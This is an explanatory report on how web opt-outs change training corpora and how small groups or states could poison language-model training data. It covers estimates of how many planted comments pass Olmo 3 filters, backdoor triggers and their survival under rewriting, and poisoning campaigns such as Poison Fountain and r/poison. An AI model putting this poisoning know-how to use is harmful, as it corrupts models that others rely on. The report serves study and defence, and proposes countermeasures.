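The lowest rate matches the share of tokens withdrawn from FineWeb-Edu, and the highest matches the share of reputable news sites that block at least one AI crawler. A fact reported only by reputable news sites is therefore much more exposed to opt-outs than one that also appears in encyclopaedias, blogs and government pages.

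The 0.1% figure assumes that opt-outs are independent, which they often aren't. Several newspapers may have the same owner, and publishers in one industry tend to respond to the same events. If one company owns all five pages and makes a single decision for them, the chance that the fact disappears is 25%.

Original reporting is the extreme case because only one page carries it at first. If that page opts out before a crawler reaches it, the training corpus lacks the fact until someone else reports it. Important stories usually spread within hours, but a local investigation or a specialist's measurements may never appear anywhere else. Publishers of such material have the most to gain from opting out if they want to sell access. If they opted out, models' scores on general benchmarks would hardly change, because those benchmarks mostly test widely known facts.

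### What remains when reliable sites leave

Opt-outs can change the mix of a corpus as well as its size, because some kinds of site use them much more than others. Fan and colleagues found that removing opted-out sites from FineWeb-Edu reduced the share of news articles and of science and technology pages, and increased the share of personal blogs. They found little other change.

The difference between reliable and unreliable news sites is much larger. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared the reputable sites with misinformation sites, which the same organisation rates low on credibility and factual accuracy. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Popularity does not fully explain this. The two groups were similarly distributed among the 10,000 most popular sites, but their distributions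 differed below that level.

In May 2025, 52.5% of reputable sites and 4.8% of misinformation sites blocked GPTBot. Suppose a news corpus has nine pages from reputable sites for every page from a misinformation site, and every site supplies the same number of pages. If the developer removes the sites that block GPTBot, the share from misinformation sites rises from 10% to about 18%. The researchers did not examine any training data, so this only illustrates what their rates would imply. Quality filters, older copies and republished articles could reduce the change.

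The difference between reputable and misinformation sites is less clear in server-level blocking. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested homepages under ClaudeBot's name, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused. The gap in what a crawler can fetch may therefore be smaller than the gap in robots.txt rules. For Anthropic's other crawler name, however, 18.0% of reputable sites and 10.2% of misinformation sites refused.

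A larger share of pages from unreliable sites does not automatically mean more false answers, because many of those pages contain no false claims and true accounts in the rest of the corpus help offset the false ones. The risk is greater for a recent or local story that few reliable sites cover, since a few opt-outs could leave mostly false accounts. The compliant model did worse on misleading statements, which is consistent with this, but Fan and colleagues did not test whether unreliable sites were the cause.

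## Can a small group put enough text into a corpus?

The thresholds in poisoning experiments count documents that a model actually trains on. Most text published on the web is never used for training, because crawlers miss some of it and developers discard much of the rest. A text's inclusion probability is the chance that it ends up in the final training corpus once it is on a web page. Dividing a threshold by this probability gives the number of pages on which a group would have to place its text.

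### The first price

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to estimate the cost of controlling part of a large training set. It studied ten public datasets, most of them captioned images, whose publishers distributed lists of web addresses instead of the files themselves. Anyone who controlled a listed address could change what later users downloaded. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, would have cost $60 in 2023. With $1,000, someone could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset.

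This was cheap because the lists were public, so a buyer knew in advance which items would be in the training data. The researchers warned the maintainers, who added a check to six of the ten datasets so users can confirm that a file hasn't changed since it was listed. Someone who writes on an ordinary web page has no such list and can't know whether a developer will keep the page.

### From a comment to a corpus

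Graf and colleagues estimated the inclusion probability for public comments on web pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive for signs of a comment section. In archived copies of pages that had one, they replaced existing comments with planted texts of about 38 words. They then ran these copies through Olmo 3's text extraction and filtering steps. Each row of the table gives the share that passed that step, out of what had passed the steps above it.

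| Step | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Page carries comments | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| Page passes language filters | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All steps | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of pages, and $0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055$ is about 0.0013, or 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, but the team do not consider the difference significant. Having a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds did not significantly improve their pass rate.

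Whether text gets into a corpus depends heavily on where it appears. Graf and colleagues also examined more than a million advertising slots on archived pages and found no text advertisements, because browsers load the advertisements separately. The probability that text in those advertisements will be included is therefore practically zero.

The estimate for comments could be wrong in either direction. The team posted nothing on real websites, so they could not measure how many comments spam filters or moderators would have stopped. They also counted every page with comments, but in a separate count only 23% of such pages accepted posts without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the overall figure would fall to about 0.03%. The estimate also covers only one openly documented pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl different pages and filter them differently.

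Graf and colleagues compare 0.13% of documents with Wikipedia's smaller share of the Olmo 3 data, 0.067%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages and 0.067% is a share of finished documents. Reaching 0.13% would also take a planted comment on every page that has comments.

### How many comments a threshold requires

To get 250 comments into the corpus at this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages. Most of those pages would have no comments, so the attacker would post about 6,300 comments. Graf and colleagues consider this volume feasible for automated software.

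However, the figure of 250 comes from an experiment by Souly and colleagues in which the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 38-word comment has about 50. The table, which uses the 0.13% estimate throughout, shows how much the answer changes with the unit in which the threshold is constant.

| Target | Comments in the corpus | Comments posted | Random pages tried |
|---|---|---|---|
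| Same number of documents as the gibberish backdoor | 250 | 6,300 | 190,000 |
| Same number of tokens as the gibberish backdoor | 8,400 | 210,000 | 6 million |
| 0.001% of the Olmo 3 pretraining tokens | 1.2 million | 30 million | 880 million |

The last row uses the smallest dose that led Graf and colleagues' own models to favour a planted brand, though fine-tuning mostly removed the effect. A small group might manage the first row, but the third would be a huge operation and hard to hide from the platforms that host the comments.

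The first two rows are also optimistic for an attacker, because the filtering test planted comments that were fluent questions and answers. Gibberish might pass the same filters less easily.

### Rewriting and other defences

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects four kinds of poison, using about 260 to 310 pages for each. Gibberish survived on 1.2% of pages and repeated instructions on 1.0%. For the backdoor meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, 70% of the harmful answers survived, but the trigger survived on only 6.7% of pages. Claims that one brand was better than another survived on 65.3%.

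Rewriting therefore protects best against rare triggers, which take the fewest documents to plant, and much less against ordinary-looking claims, which take many more. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted with rules stated in prose might also survive rewriting fairly well, but nobody has tested this.

The team propose several defences. Developers could remove comments when extracting text, or filter them separately from the main article. They could also give less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, or compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag newly added user text. Websites could require accounts, limit how fast people post and look for repetitive comments. The publishing system WordPress runs 85% of the comment pages the team counted, so a change to its default settings could reach much of the web.

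Large platforms already remove a lot of planted text for their own reasons. Reddit's updated systems stop about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, according to *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (Hutchinson, 2026). These measures would make planted text less likely to enter a corpus, even before a developer filters the data.

### A theory of small groups

People other than attackers may also want to change a model. Freelancers, for example, might want a job platform's software to rate them fairly, and they already supply its training data. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) asked what share of contributors such a group needs.

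In their model, a group makes up a share $a$ of the people whose data a company trains on. Each member adds an agreed signal to their data, such as an unusual symbol in a résumé, and attaches an agreed label. The group succeeds when the trained model gives that label to new inputs that carry the signal. If $\xi$ is the share of everyone else's data that already carries the signal, the success rate $S$ satisfies

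$$S(a) \ge 1 - \frac{1-a}{a}\cdot\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\Delta+\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\cdot\xi$$

Here $\Delta$ measures how strongly the other data favour a rival label when the signal is present, and is at most 1. The term $\varepsilon$ measures how far the model falls short of the best possible classifier, with 0 for a perfect one. For a perfect classifier and the largest possible $\Delta$, the bound simplifies to

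$$S(a) \ge 1 - \frac{1-a}{a}\,\xi$$

The reason is a simple count of votes. Take any input $x$ that carries the signal, and let $P^*(x)$ and $P_0(x)$ be how common it is in the group's data and in everyone else's. The group casts $a P^*(x)$ votes for its label, and the others cast at most $(1-a)P_0(x)$ votes for a rival. The group can lose only where

$$P^*(x) \le \frac{1-a}{a}\,P_0(x)$$

Summing both sides over the inputs where the group loses gives the group's failure rate on the left. The $P_0(x)$ terms on the right sum to at most $\xi$, so the failure rate is at most $\xi(1-a)/a$.

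Suppose the group supplies 0.1% of the data, so that $(1-a)/a$ is 999. If 0.01% of the other data carries the signal, the group has ten examples for each competing one and is guaranteed a success rate of at least 90%. If 0.1% of the other data carries it, the group has only one example for each competing one, and the guarantee falls to 0.1%. The group could still succeed in that case, because the formula gives only a minimum.

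The formula's predictions about competing data broadly match the results of the experiments on false claims. Tian and Rizoiu's models were almost evenly divided between true and false answers when they had seen about as many false capitals as true ones. The formula also helps to explain why a backdoor needs so little text. For a rare trigger, $\xi$ is close to zero, so the guarantee is close to 100% at almost any share.

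But the theory can't give a minimum number of documents. It assumes the company knows the exact distribution of its data, as if it had unlimited data, so even a tiny share contains plenty of examples. Real models learn from a finite number of examples, and in Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few. A poorly trained model also responds less. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the 90% guarantee in the example drops to 50%.

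### Résumés, playlists and books

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés, training a small language model more than 2,000 times to predict each person's skills. When group members could change both the text and the label, they controlled the model's predictions by changing fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés, or 0.5%. When they could change only the text, they needed to change about 10% of the résumés that already had the target label, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset. Even then, the model usually listed the target skill but did not consistently rank it first.

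The difference matters for language models because a writer on the web controls all of a text they plant, much as the first group controlled both text and label, whereas a worker on a platform often can't choose how the company labels their data. Assigning random labels to some of the other résumés made the text-only method more effective, which confirmed that competing data matter. Fewer passes through the data made both methods less effective.

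A group can influence a recommendation system with an even smaller share. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) simulated fans who each added the same new song to a playlist, at a position chosen to suit the surrounding songs. The researchers trained a public version of a model from the streaming service Deezer on a million Spotify playlists. With as few as 60 altered playlists, the model recommended the song up to 25 times as often as its share of the training data would suggest. Putting the song in the same position in every playlist had little effect.

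Sixty playlists are about 0.006% of a million, so a 25-fold gain means the system recommends the song for roughly 0.15% of playlists. That could matter a great deal to an unknown musician, but it is far from control of the system. The song was also new to the data, so there were no existing playlists to compete with.

More recent studies examine less favourable conditions. *Sync or Sink* (2025) derives limits on success when members coordinate badly or several groups act at once. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), two groups plant different signals in the same résumé data, each aiming at its own label. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) considers companies that train with differential privacy, which makes a group's task harder.

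Some of this work studies large groups. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to recommend books, using the records of 85,238 readers. It simulated a group containing 80% of the readers who mainly liked very popular books, a larger share than most real campaigns could recruit. The group's members altered their records to favour less popular authors.

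Recruitment is difficult partly because people can benefit without taking part. Hardt and colleagues describe this with a simple condition. If joining costs $c$ and outsiders receive a fraction $\gamma$ of the benefit, joining is worthwhile only when

$$S(a) - c > \gamma S(a), \qquad \text{or} \qquad S(a) > \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

If the burden of joining is a tenth of the benefit of complete success, and people who don't join still get 80% of the benefit, a person gains from joining only once the success rate is above 50%. The first members therefore need some other reason to join, such as anger at the company or payment from an organiser.

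### Campaigns against AI companies

Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, asks website owners to link to a stream of corrupted text so that AI companies' crawlers will collect it. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that the text is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. On the project's website, the organisers call machine intelligence a threat to humanity and say they want to damage AI systems in response. An anonymous participant said the project's members work for major American AI companies.

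Nobody has published a reliable measure of how many websites take part. Landymore wrote at the launch that it was unclear how widely people would adopt the method. In April, AI Minor News Flash's *Feed the AI Some Poison!* (2026) reported that the movement aimed to supply a terabyte of corrupted data a day by the end of the year. At roughly four bytes per token, that would be 250 billion tokens a day, nearly the size of the largest corpus Souly and colleagues used. But this is a target for how much text crawlers download, and a developer can discard that text or block the addresses that supply it.

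Souly and colleagues' paper inspired Poison Fountain, according to a report by The Register quoted in Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*. The paper's 250 documents planted a backdoor, though the report describes the paper as showing that a few malicious documents can degrade a model's quality. Faulty code without a trigger has to compete with all the correct code in the corpus, so the paper gives little reason to think that a small amount of Poison Fountain's text would make a model worse at programming.

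Other campaigns spread obvious nonsense. The Reddit community r/poison started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members posted a made-up story that Donald Trump had died of rabies in June, and for a time the AI search summary from the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated it as fact. Reddit told the outlet that it had taken no action against the community because its posts are clearly satire. The number of followers is a poor guide to how many people write posts, or how much of their writing reaches a training corpus.

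### Search results are not training data

The false report about Trump is evidence of an effect on search, and probably not on a trained model. An AI search tool finds web pages when a user asks a question and bases its answer on them. A false page can therefore change the answer soon after publication without changing the model's parameters, and the answer can return to normal once the page drops out of the results. The rabies story appeared and disappeared in this way within about ten weeks.

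The thresholds for training don't apply to answers from a search tool, because the tool may rely on only a few pages, especially on a subject that nobody else has written about. *AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026) recounts how Google's AI Overviews described an invented cat that wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese. Businesses use the same weakness to sell products. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that sellers of peptides flooded a Reddit forum for "biohackers" with posts intended to influence chatbots' answers.

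To show that a campaign has changed a trained model, a researcher would have to turn off the model's access to search and, ideally, compare it with a model trained on the same data without the campaign's text. Outsiders can't usually do this with commercial models, so most of the evidence comes from smaller models and from measurements of what web corpora contain.

### Evidence from a Wikipedia campaign

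The closest study of a real campaign is *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026). It examines 125 edits that a volunteer group called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians made to 115 Wikipedia articles, adding sourced information about animal welfare to pages on subjects such as restaurant chains and politicians. The paper concludes that these edits measurably shape how language models deal with animal welfare. Gnauck is a member of the group.

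Wikipedia suits such a campaign because most developers include it in their training data, often with extra weight. An edit that survives there is far more likely to enter a training corpus than a comment on a random page. The edits followed Wikipedia's rules and were not false, so there was no obvious reason for moderators or filters to remove them.

The experiments do not show what 125 edits would do in a full corpus, though. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 118 passages from the campaign and another on 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages. Perplexity on animal welfare text was 8.4 for the first copy, 12.4 for the second and 11.9 for the original model. Any model should get better at predicting the kind of text it has just trained on, and the campaign's text was all of the first copy's fine-tuning data. In pretraining, it would be a tiny share.

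Brazilek and colleagues also estimated which passages most influenced a model's answers. They fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter model on both sets of passages together and repeated this five times in different orders. Each time, the ten passages with the most influence on questions about animal welfare all came from the campaign. On other questions about the same companies and people, only four to six of the top ten did, which is about what chance would produce. The unrelated passages contained little about animal welfare, so this shows only that relevant text has more influence than irrelevant text, not that the volunteers' edits mattered more than the animal welfare text others had already written.

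The researchers acknowledge that they measured predictions rather than what a chatbot says in conversation. They argue that larger commercial models have also trained on Wikipedia and so have already learned from the edits. That is plausible, but an edit's presence in the training data is not evidence that it changed the model.

### State media and state-linked networks

Governments can publish far more text than volunteers can. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that a Russian network known as Pravda published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to fill AI training data than to attract human readers. If each article were about 840 tokens long, the average for a web page in the Olmo 3 pool, the articles would contain 3 billion tokens. Before any filtering, they would make up 0.05% of the Olmo 3 pretraining corpus. If only 5.5% of them passed the filters, as in the simulation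 with comments, the share would be about 0.003%.

Graf and colleagues' models shifted their preferences at doses above and below 0.003%, but all the text in those doses promoted a single brand. A news network covers many subjects in many languages, so text supporting any one claim would make up a much smaller share. Developers can also remove known propaganda sites by address. TildeOpen's developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of their data before training, and they know of no earlier language model whose developers did so.

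A small group can more easily influence the training data in languages with little text on the web. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) assembled 118 million articles from state media and compared them with web crawls of the kind developers use for training. State media accounted for as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. In such a language, an outlet can supply a large share of the data with an amount of text that would be negligible in English, and there are fewer independent pages to dilute it.

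These figures describe what is available for training, not its effect on a model. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* finds that access to state media can influence a model's answers when it retrieves articles during a conversation, particularly by making the answers differ more between languages. For effects that come from training, it cites *State media control influences large language models* (Waight and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). State media have appeared in web crawls for years and come from many outlets, so their influence would be weak evidence of what a few people could achieve with a new campaign.
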